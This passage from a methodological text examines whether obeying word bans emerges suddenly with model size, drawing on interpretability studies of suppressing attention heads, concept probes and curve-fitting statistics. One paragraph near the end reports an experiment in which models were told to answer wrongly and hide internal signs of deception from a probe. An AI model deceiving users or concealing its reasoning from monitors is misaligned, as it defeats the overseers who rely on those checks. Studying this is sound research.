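A gradual improvement can still make a practical difference at a particular model size. Suppose a model's failure rate halves whenever its size quadruples, from 16% at 1 billion parameters to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% at 256 billion. A company that can tolerate a forbidden word in 5% of replies can use the 16-billion-parameter model, while one that can tolerate only 1% needs the 256-billion-parameter model. The models become acceptable to the two companies at different sizes, but nothing special happens inside the network at either size.

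*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining emergence relative to a threshold that the observer chooses. If failures fall as a × N^(−α), the smallest model that meets a tolerance t has

N = (a / t)^(1/α)

In the example α is 0.5, so a tolerance ten times as strict requires a model a hundred times as large. This kind of definition is useful for planning, but it counts any smooth improvement that crosses a chosen threshold as emergent. A study of inhibitory control should report such crossings as thresholds of usefulness and reserve "emergent" for changes that scoring can't explain.

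The failure rate at which a model becomes useful also depends on how people use it. If software discards every reply that contains the forbidden word and asks for another, a model that fails 63% of the time needs fewer than three attempts on average. One that fails 95% of the time needs about 20, which may be acceptable for a short text. Without the filter, neither model would be much use. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds.

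A sharp rise in suppression strength can also produce only a small fall in failures. Suppose the suppression strength of a ban is zero in every model up to 16 billion parameters and 1 in the next. If P0 is 95%, the failure rate falls only from 95% to 87%. This jump in strength would be a better candidate for emergence than a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but hardly any user would notice it.

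## What model internals and training checkpoints add

Suppose a 16-billion-parameter model uses a banned word in 59% of its replies, and a 64-billion-parameter model from the same family does so in 15%. The larger model may have a mechanism for suppressing words that the smaller one lacks, or both may have the same mechanism at different strengths. Failure rates and suppression strength can't show which explanation is right because they measure only the model's output.

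Some evidence comes from attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer of a transformer. Researchers can test what a head does by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, which removes anything specific to the current prompt. Activation patching, which Rana used to trace suppression to the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, instead inserts activity from a different run. Both methods change the computation, so they can show that a component affects the answer. A probe is a small classifier that detects, for example, whether a model's internal activity contains information about bears. Because it leaves the computation unchanged, its success doesn't show that the model uses that information.

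The developers of some research models release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use these to watch a mechanism develop in a model of fixed size.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained most of what one attention head does in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given the text "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love", which has just appeared. Head 7 in layer 10 attends to that first "love" and lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

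In a sample of the cases where the head helped most on ordinary web text, 80% fitted this description. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything else the head does, so that it could only lower the scores of words it attended to, and could only use the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The reduced head still reproduced 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

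They don't know why such heads develop. One possibility is that the heads correct earlier parts of the network that copy words too readily. Another is that they make the model less overconfident.

Another head, in layer 11, also suppresses copying. If researchers remove the layer-10 head, the repeated word still has a high score when it reaches layer 11, and the head there often suppresses it instead. Researchers who remove one head at a time can therefore underestimate how much suppression a model has. If larger models have more of these backup heads, they could appear to rely less on suppression even though they have more of it.

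### How a suppressing head developed during training

*Copying Before Suppression* tracks suppression through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The models read sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", but "John" has appeared twice. A model is correct if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%.

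All three models started near chance, got worse and then recovered. Accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model fell to 31.7% after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, and later rose to nearly 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dipped in nine other training runs of the same model size, to 27.7% on average.

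However, the dip reflects a preference between two unlikely words. At the lowest point, the model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On 98.7% of prompts, its most likely next word was neither name.

To find the cause, the researchers looked for attention heads that made the wrong name more likely, and found 21 among the 144 in the smallest model. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. The same procedure worked in the other two models. They then kept the prompt the same but changed which name these heads read at the earlier mention. The heads now promoted the substituted name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

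In each model, the head that contributed most to the right preference at the end of training attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. When accuracy was at its lowest, this head had hardly any effect. At that point in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.9% of the head's attention went to the later mention of the repeated name, compared with 85% a thousand steps later.

The researchers then copied the head's parameters from the end of training into the model at its lowest point, leaving everything else unchanged:

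| | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Head's attention to the repeated name at that point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Its attention at the end of training | 93% | 34% | 53% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Share of the eventual improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The last row uses the difference between the two names' scores rather than accuracy. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11%, so the benefit didn't come from adding mature parameters in general. The suppressing head explained only part of the benefit, since adding eight heads that promote the right name raised recovery from 68% to 88% in the 410-million-parameter model.

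The researchers tested whether the early head was doing the same thing as the mature one, only too weakly, by multiplying its output by up to sixteen. In the smallest model, this raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%. The head therefore had to change what it computed, which a curve of accuracy over training couldn't have shown.

The experiment doesn't show that the change was abrupt, though. Multiplying a head's output doesn't change where it attends, and attention can rise from 1% to 85% while the scores that determine it increase steadily. The checkpoints were also a thousand steps apart, too far to follow the transition closely.

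### Whether suppression appears at a particular size

Much larger Pythia models went through the same dip at the same point in training as the 160-million-parameter model. At 2,000 steps, accuracy was down to 32.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 42.0% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not trace individual heads at these sizes.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced copy suppression heads in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes, but varied in how fast they developed and how strong they were. Larger models didn't always learn sooner. On the name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

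If suppression of forbidden words developed in this way, small models would acquire it too, given enough training, and a threshold in model size would be unlikely. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, so their results could not have revealed a mechanism that develops only in large models. They also studied only one family of models, all trained on the same data.

The training data can affect whether suppression develops at all. In another experiment in *Copying Before Suppression*, the researchers trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of text based on the name task. They then tested the models on new names:

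| Share of name-task text | Dip below chance, then recovery? | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | Yes | 90.3% |
| 15% | Yes | 91.0% |
| 30% | No dip | 75.7% |

The models were all the same size, but only some learned to prefer the right name. Models of the same size may also differ in whether they learn to follow prohibitions if developers include different numbers of prohibitions in post-training.

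### Why a repeated word is not a forbidden word

The Pythia models learned to lower the probability of the repeated name, "John", because that helped them predict text. They did this without being told not to say "John", so it doesn't require understanding an instruction.

Copy suppression doesn't depend on which answer is right. Tigges and colleagues note that copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 Small's performance on the name task because they make the right name less likely, but help in Pythia because they make the wrong name less likely.

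A head of this kind might still reduce failures on a test of prohibitions. After "Do not use the word 'Paris'", it could lower the score of "Paris" because the word is in the prompt and the model is about to repeat it. But it could do the same after "The word 'Paris' has five letters", or even after "Use the word 'Paris'". It would then increase suppression strength but not necessarily the effect of forbidding. To show that a head helps a model obey bans, researchers have to find that it lowers the word's score more under a ban than after a neutral mention.

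*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) comes closer to prohibitions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers found attention components that carry information from "not" to the concept it negates. They also found heads in late layers that promote the positive answer despite the "not". Disabling late attention greatly improved accuracy on negative prompts. A model can therefore process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer because other heads outweigh it. (In Rana's model, late attention lowered the forbidden word's score on average, so disabling it there might have made matters worse.)

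Failures might therefore also fall with size because the heads that promote the obvious answer are weaker in larger models, while the mechanism that suppresses it is unchanged.

### Suppressing a word and suppressing its representation

Candussio and colleagues forbade words in Taboo by putting the ban in the prompt, blocking the forbidden tokens during generation, or editing the model's internal activity to suppress the concepts. Blocking the tokens of "knife" leaves the model's representation of a knife intact, so the model may still write "blade". Suppressing the concept could affect both words.

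If a ban covers only the use of a word, a model that still represents the word internally hasn't failed. It may even need that representation to recognise what it has to avoid, as in Wegner's account, where people automatically check for thoughts they are trying to suppress.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* trained probes to detect 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The concept appeared in 48.3% of replies when requested and in none when directly banned, but the paper excluded replies that broke the ban, and only 375 of 408 remain. If all 33 missing replies contained the concept, the true failure rate was 8%.

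The probes still detected the concept under the ban. Here are some of their average scores, between 0 and 1, from activity at the tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | Concept left out | Concept banned | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In the earliest layers, the concept's scores were almost identical whether it was banned or requested. From layer 8 onwards, the concept was most detectable when it was requested, less so when it was banned, and least when it was left out. A full ironic rebound would have made it more detectable when banned than when requested.

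In layer 3, the concept was much more detectable at the last token alone under the ban (a score of 0.67) than under the request (0.37). This may just reflect word order, because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" continues for three more words.

The row for layer 0 suggests that the probes partly detect the prompt's wording. Scores are already 0.80 at this layer, which is the input to the network before any attention or other processing. The model can't have begun to suppress anything or monitor its reply yet.

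Bans that described a concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", raised Llama's average probe score from 0.14 to 0.55, compared with 0.77 for a request. The probes were therefore responding to more than the concept's name, though they could still have been responding to the words of the description.

To look for signs of active use, the researchers measured how close the replies were in meaning to the banned concept. Replies under the ban were 0.012 closer than replies to prompts that left the concept out, a tenth of the difference a request made. But replies were closer still to the concept when the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers, so the slight shift may come from adding any ban at all.

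Some attention heads attended more to the concept when it was banned than when it was requested, even though average attention to it was slightly lower under the ban. These heads might help the model obey the ban, but the researchers did not intervene on them to test this.

The name task shows why an intervention is needed. When the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy was lowest, a simple classifier could tell from its internal activity whether a name had been repeated. As the researchers removed more of this signal, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0%, while removing random signals made little difference. If the signal had caused the wrong preference, removing it should have raised accuracy.

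A similar test for bans would remove the trace of the forbidden concept while the model writes its reply. If failures increased, the model was probably using the trace to obey the ban. If failures fell, the trace was acting as a cue for the forbidden word. No change in failures would suggest that the model wasn't using the trace, unless other parts of the network compensated for its removal.

### Telling models not to think of a word

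The white bear study covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but a 2026 study repeated Lindsey's Claude experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. As in the original, the prompts told each model to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "mirrors".

The researchers supplied the sentence as the model's reply, so the text was the same in both conditions. They measured the word's trace only in the reply to avoid reading it directly from the prompt. They identified the trace from the activity that a request such as "Tell me about mirrors" produced.

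Every model, including one with only 270 million parameters, had a clear trace of the word when told to think about it. When the models were told not to think about it, the trace was close to the baseline for unrelated words, though often slightly above it. The gap between the two conditions showed no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, but each family had too few models to rule out a trend.

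The same gap would also appear without any suppression if "think about mirrors" strengthened the trace and "don't think about mirrors" did nothing. Measuring suppression requires comparing the negative instruction with a neutral mention, as with bans.

The one difference in the largest Qwen models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, was that the trace under "think" faded most clearly to baseline by the final layer. The trace remained in many smaller models, yet they still gave a high probability to copying the sentence correctly, so a strong trace near the output doesn't necessarily make a model write the word.

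The same researchers also told two Qwen3 models to give wrong answers to some questions and to suppress any internal sign of deception. Both models kept giving wrong answers, but telling them to suppress the signs did not lower their scores on a deception probe. The probe covered only one concept, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

### What internal evidence could show about emergence

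To support a claim of emergence with internal evidence, researchers would have to find a component in the larger models that makes a forbidden word less likely because of the ban. Removing it should make failures more common. They would then have to search all of the smaller models for anything that does the same thing. Checking only the corresponding attention head isn't enough, because Tigges and colleagues found that heads can lose a function during training while others take it over.

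If failures fall suddenly between two sizes, the search could have several results:

| What the smaller model contains | Likely explanation for the fall |
|---|---|
| Components that suppress the forbidden word in the same way, but less | An existing mechanism grew stronger |
| Equally strong suppression, but more promotion of the forbidden word | The balance between the two changed |
| No component that lowers the word because of the ban | A new mechanism appeared |

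The last result would be the best evidence for emergence, but only if the smaller models had enough training to develop the mechanism. Comparing checkpoints after the same amount of training text and repeating the training with different seeds would help. Researchers can transplant heads between checkpoints of the same model, or amplify a weak head to see whether it already has the right effect. Transplanting a head from a large model into a small one is harder because the networks usually have different dimensions.

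To count as emergent, a new mechanism must also be unpredictable from smaller models. In the name task, a similarly unpredictable change occurred during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later became the suppressing head gave the repeated name 4.7% of its attention at step 512, 2.1% at step 1,000 and 0.9% at step 2,000. Extrapolating from those figures would not have predicted the rise to 85% by step 3,000. A similar pattern across model sizes would support a claim of emergence, provided that other internal measurements could not have been used to predict the change either.

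## Running the full test for emergence and judging the result

A sharp rise in suppression strength counts as emergent only if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. But a researcher who has already seen all the results can usually find some simple curve that misses the largest models. The test is more convincing if the researcher writes down the prediction, and the rule for judging it, before testing those models.

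### Deciding on the plan

The plan needs a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "In each family, suppression strength rises by at least 0.1 with every doubling in parameters, and a straight line fitted to the five smallest models predicts the two largest." It also needs one main measure, and suppression strength is the natural choice, with the failure rate and the effect of forbidding as secondary measures. A researcher who calculates all three and reports whichever one jumps has three chances to find emergence by luck.

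The plan should also list the questions, the wording of the bans, the models, how refusals will be handled, and the curves to compare. It should state the smallest slope that would matter. Without that threshold, researchers could never conclude that size makes no difference, because a measured slope is almost never exactly zero.

Studies of scaling often leave out such details. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers. Of these, 29 described their evaluation, 28 described how they fitted their curves, and 17 released their scores or models. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. The choice of which parameters to count can matter a lot for small models. The smallest Pythia model has about 70 million parameters, but only 19 million outside the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers. Counting only the 19 million moves its point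 on the graph by nearly two doublings of model size.

### Questions and control conditions

The questions should cover the whole range of P0, for example with equal numbers in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. A question can move up a band as models grow, so comparing models within the same band requires a large pool of questions.

Every model then gets each question in four versions: with no mention of the word, with a neutral mention, with the ban, and with a ban on an unrelated word. Every model also gets the comprehension checks. If a small model fails those checks, its suppression strength is unknown, and plotting it as zero could create a false threshold.

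At least two wordings of the ban are worth testing, because the details of a test can change the shape of a curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two projects that tested models on some of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, one project's scores improved smoothly and the other's changed direction. The second project used fewer answer choices, though other details differed too.

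### How many questions and how many replies

Suppose a model never breaks a ban in n independent trials. The highest failure rate p compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This rate is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

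Repeated replies to one prompt are not independent. A model that finds "Paris" easy to avoid will probably avoid it in nearly every reply, so the fifteenth reply adds little to the first. With k questions and m replies to each,

effective number of trials = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same question. If ρ is 0.5, then 300 replies to 20 questions are worth only about 38 independent trials, and a perfect record allows a true failure rate of about 8%. More replies hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed k/ρ, which is 40 here. More questions do. At the same correlation, Rana's 40,000 replies to 2,500 questions would be worth about 4,700 independent trials.

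In *CogBattery*, none of the nine largest models made an error on no-go trials, but all of them were tested on the same three trial sequences. They also always gave their most likely answer, so a model with a 40% chance of writing PRESS on each no-go trial would still have made no errors.

The standard error of average suppression strength is roughly s/√k, where s is the standard deviation across questions and k is the number of questions. If s is 2, then 400 questions give a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% interval of about ±0.2. Reaching that precision in each of five bands of P0 takes 2,000 questions. These figures assume the researcher reads probabilities directly from the model, because estimating them from replies adds error.

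### Analysing by question and by family

All models should get the same questions so that the family regression can include a term for each question's difficulty. To estimate the uncertainty in a family's slope, the researcher can draw questions at random with replacement, keeping every model's results on a question together, then recalculate the slope and repeat this several thousand times. Drawing individual replies instead would treat replies to the same question as independent and make the slope's confidence interval too narrow.

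*CogBattery* applied the same idea to families, resampling them whole 5,000 times. It also left out each of its 23 families in turn, and the models' Stroop interference still exceeded people's by 31.8 to 36.7 percentage points, so no single family was responsible for the gap. With only two families, resampling is useless, because every draw contains one of them twice or each of them once. A study with two families should report them separately and draw a general conclusion only if they agree.

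### Choosing sizes, and what a curve cannot locate

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows the danger of testing too few sizes. It fitted straight lines, on logarithmic scales, to the scores of three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On most of its nine measures, the line explained 76 to 86% of the variation, which it interprets as a sign of "emergence-like jumps". But with three points, a line would explain at least 80% of the variation about 30% of the time even if size had no effect, so these figures are poor evidence for or against a straight line.

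The paper also calls gradual improvement on one measure "definitively falsified" because some neighbouring models in each family differed by more than a set amount. But a steep straight line would also produce large differences. The paper notes that fitting a curve with a break requires at least five model sizes.

Seven sizes are better, because the researcher can fit curves to five and hold out two. Few model families have that many. Pythia has eight and Cerebras-GPT has seven, but both consist of older base models. Qwen3 has six dense models, but a jump at the largest could be due to its different post-training.

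Some features of a curve are impossible to locate, however many questions the study includes:

- **Gaps between sizes.** If strength is low at 8 billion parameters and high at 32 billion, the change could have happened anywhere in between. A fitted value of "14.2 billion" depends on the formula, because there is no model in the gap to check it.
- **Ceilings.** If a large model never fails, the study can only give a minimum for its strength. With a P0 of 90% and 300 independent trials, that minimum is 6.8.
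- **Floors.** If a small model says the word in every reply with and without the ban, counting replies can't detect a small suppression effect. The rise may have begun at a smaller size than the curve suggests.

In the last two cases, the graph should show a range for the model instead of a point.

### Three curves for suppression strength

Let x be the number of doublings in parameters since the smallest model, and S the suppression strength. Three simple curves are worth comparing:

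| Curve | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | S = a + bx | The same gain with every doubling |
| Change of slope | S = a + bx + c × max(0, x − k) | A steady gain that becomes faster or slower at k |
| Quadratic | S = a + bx + dx² | A gain that steadily grows or shrinks |

The quadratic matters because a steadily accelerating curve can look like a threshold when there are only a few points. A quadratic can also describe a U-shape.

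Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, use a smooth version of the curve with a change of slope to predict many kinds of performance. For one break, their formula is

y = a + b × N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

where N is scale, d is the scale at which the break occurs, c₁ is the change in slope on a log-log plot and f is how gradual the break is. They fitted it to smaller scales and tested its predictions at larger ones. It was the most accurate of five formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

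However, unless Caballero and colleagues state otherwise, the points they fitted already included the region around the break. A sharp break is much harder to predict from smaller models than a gradual one. For a model at half the scale of the break, with c₁ equal to 1, a gradual break (f = 1) already lowers the second term of the formula by a third, while a sharp break (f = 0.1) lowers it by 0.01%, which is far too little to measure.

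If suppression strength has a sharp threshold, measuring it in smaller models would therefore not reveal that threshold in advance. Measuring something else, such as changes inside the network, might still predict it.

### Predicting the larger models from the smaller ones

To make a held-out prediction, the researcher fits the curves to the smaller models' results, calculates what each curve predicts for the larger models, and only then tests them. Each prediction needs an interval as well as a single value. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling curves don't provide an interval.

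Predictions often fail for reasons other than emergence. Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 downstream tasks from earlier work and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, had no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. A missed prediction is therefore weak evidence of a threshold unless the smaller models followed a clear trend.

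Accuracy tends to be more predictable in more controlled comparisons. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that it often follows a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. The paper adds that post-training can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute, so base and post-trained models need separate predictions.

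Fitting a separate curve to each question may also help. Hu and colleagues did this to predict their largest model's success rate on programming problems so closely. The true rate was 5.99%, whereas a single curve fitted to the average predicted 6.55%. The separate curves were closer in three of four such tests, but these were short extrapolations because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one.

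Li and colleagues report no agreement on how far predictions can be extrapolated. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The predictions were still accurate at 268 million, but curves from independent sets of training runs diverged when extended much further. The team recommends using a few widely spaced model sizes rather than many similar ones.

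They also found that small models are much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. With randomly chosen settings, 7.9% of runs at 4 million parameters came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small model may therefore suppress words badly because its developer chose poor settings. One way to check is to measure every model's loss on the same text. If one model's loss is well above the family's trend, its suppression strength may be misleading.

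### An invented example with seven sizes

Suppose a researcher measures suppression strength in five models, each twice the size of the last, and gets 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Each doubling adds 0.3, which reduces the odds of the forbidden word by a further 26% if P0 stays the same. The straight line predicts 1.9 and 2.2 for the next two models.

These five strengths lie exactly on the line, so an interval calculated from their scatter would have no width at all. The uncertainty has to come from elsewhere. Suppose each strength has a standard error of 0.1 from the choice of questions, and that retraining a model with a different seed changes its strength by a standard deviation of 0.2. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.22. The table gives the resulting 95% prediction intervals and two possible outcomes:

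| Parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | – | – | – | – | – | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.5) | 2.2 (1.5 to 2.9) |
| Gradual outcome | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Sudden outcome | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The gradual outcome supports steady improvement because its strengths, 1.9 and 2.3, are both well within the intervals. In the sudden outcome, both strengths are far above the intervals. If P0 is 90%, a strength of 5.0 means the largest model fails 6% of the time instead of the predicted 50%.

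A quadratic fitted to the first five models makes the same predictions but with much wider intervals, 0.9 to 2.9 and 0.4 to 4.0. The strengths of 3.4 and 5.0 fall outside these too, so steady acceleration is not a good explanation either. Strengths of 2.6 and 3.6 would have been too high for the straight line but compatible with the quadratic, so the results would not have distinguished a threshold from an acceleration that began earlier.

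Errors in the first five models don't all matter equally. For the largest model, the straight line's prediction is

−0.6 × S₁ − 0.2 × S₂ + 0.2 × S₃ + 0.6 × S₄ + 1.0 × S₅

Overestimating the 16-billion-parameter model's strength by 0.3 raises the prediction by 0.3, while the same error for the 4-billion-parameter model raises it by only 0.06. Extra training runs are therefore most useful at the two ends of the fitted range, especially the upper end.

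### The penalty for choosing a break afterwards

Once all seven results are in, the researcher can fit the three curves to the whole series. The curve with a change of slope has an unfair advantage here, because the fitting procedure can place the break wherever it helps most. Suppose the researcher tries four possible positions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, at least one would find a break 19% of the time when there was none. (The true figure is lower because the tests overlap.)

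One remedy is to penalise curves with more parameters. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that choosing the curve with the best fit leads to overfitting, and describes a common alternative, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln(L) + p × ln(n)

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The curve with the lowest score is the best compromise between fit and simplicity. In the invented example, leaving out a constant that is the same for every curve, the scores are:

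| Curve | Parameters | Gradual outcome | Sudden outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 4.0 | 60.0 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| Change of slope | 4 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

In the gradual outcome, a line with a change of slope has the worst score even though it passes exactly through all seven points, because the improvement in fit is too small to justify two more parameters. In the sudden outcome, the same type of line has the best score by a wide margin.

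With only seven points, these scores are a rough guide, and the right penalty depends on the kind of break. The Akaike information criterion, a similar score, normally adds 2 for each parameter. According to *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025), the penalty for the position of a break should also be 2 if the two lines meet, but 6 if the curve jumps from one line to the other.

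The position of the break is also less certain than the fit suggests. In the sudden outcome, the best fit puts the break at 15.7 billion parameters, but only because the formula requires the two lines to meet. A jump anywhere between 16 and 32 billion would fit the results just as well.

### Repeating a candidate threshold

A sudden rise is only a candidate threshold, because it comes from one family with one training run at each size. The researcher should next make the same kind of prediction for a second family. The rise needn't occur at the same size, since the critical size can depend on the training. But if the second family continues along its straight line, the first result probably reflects something particular to how the developer trained the first family.

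Retraining with different seeds tests whether the jump was luck, but three runs may not be enough. If 40% of training runs at some size produce a model with strong suppression, there is a 22% chance that none of three runs will produce one, and six runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Zhao and colleagues point out that using the same seed number at every size doesn't make the runs comparable, because the starting parameters of a small network have no meaningful relation to those of a large one.

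Testing many seeds takes much less compute with small models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) explain that training compute grows with the square of model size if the amount of data grows in proportion. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million. Repeated runs of the smaller models could show whether a few of them already have strong suppression.

Where retraining is too expensive, researchers can use checkpoints for a different test. If the 16-billion-parameter model develops strong suppression after more training, the threshold depends on how much a model has learned rather than on size alone. Checkpoints from one run can't replace runs with different seeds, though, because they all share the same random start.

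Even a threshold that passes these tests might not be emergent. In the invented example, the smaller models have strengths of 0.4 to 1.6, so they already suppress the forbidden word to some extent, and the larger models are just unexpectedly good at it. Emergence would require strengths close to zero in the smaller models. The effect of forbidding the word would also have to be close to zero in those models, because a growing effect of naming the word could cancel out the effect of forbidding it and keep the strengths near zero.

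### What each result permits

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Strength rises, and the held-out models match the straight line in every family | Gradual improvement in these families |
| The interval for the slope lies within the range that the plan called negligible | No meaningful effect of size in the range tested |
| The interval for the slope includes both zero and a meaningful change | Undetermined |
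| Strength falls with size, or changes direction, in every family | Inverse or non-monotonic scaling |
| The failure rate jumps but strength stays on the line | Gradual improvement that looks sudden because of the scoring |
| Models pass the comprehension checks only above the size where strength rises | Undetermined, because the smaller models may not understand the ban |
| The held-out models exceed the line's prediction but not the quadratic's | Undetermined between acceleration and a threshold |
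| The held-out models exceed both predictions in one family | A candidate threshold |
| The same happens in a second family and across seeds, but smaller models already suppress the word | A threshold in improvement, but not emergence |
| The same happens, the ban has almost no effect in smaller models, and no other measurement predicted the rise | Emergence in these families |
| Families show different patterns | No general conclusion about size |
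| The largest models are at the ceiling | Undetermined above the size where they reach it |

The most basic mistakes are comparing models that differ in more than size, as the White Bear study did, and leaving out P0, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did.

A subtler mistake is to claim that an ability is absent in one model and present in the next because only the second result is statistically significant. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has a strength of 0.3, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7, and a 16-billion-parameter model has 0.5, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the second interval excludes zero. But the difference between the models is 0.2, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.8 if the errors are independent, so the models may not differ. To show that suppression is absent in the smaller model, the researcher needs a narrow interval around zero, which usually means testing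 more questions.

Decisions made during the study can have a similar effect. A researcher might drop a model because it spoils the trend, or keep adding model families until one shows a jump, and either choice may seem reasonable at the time. If the written plan lists the models and the reasons for excluding any, readers can check whether the researcher followed it.
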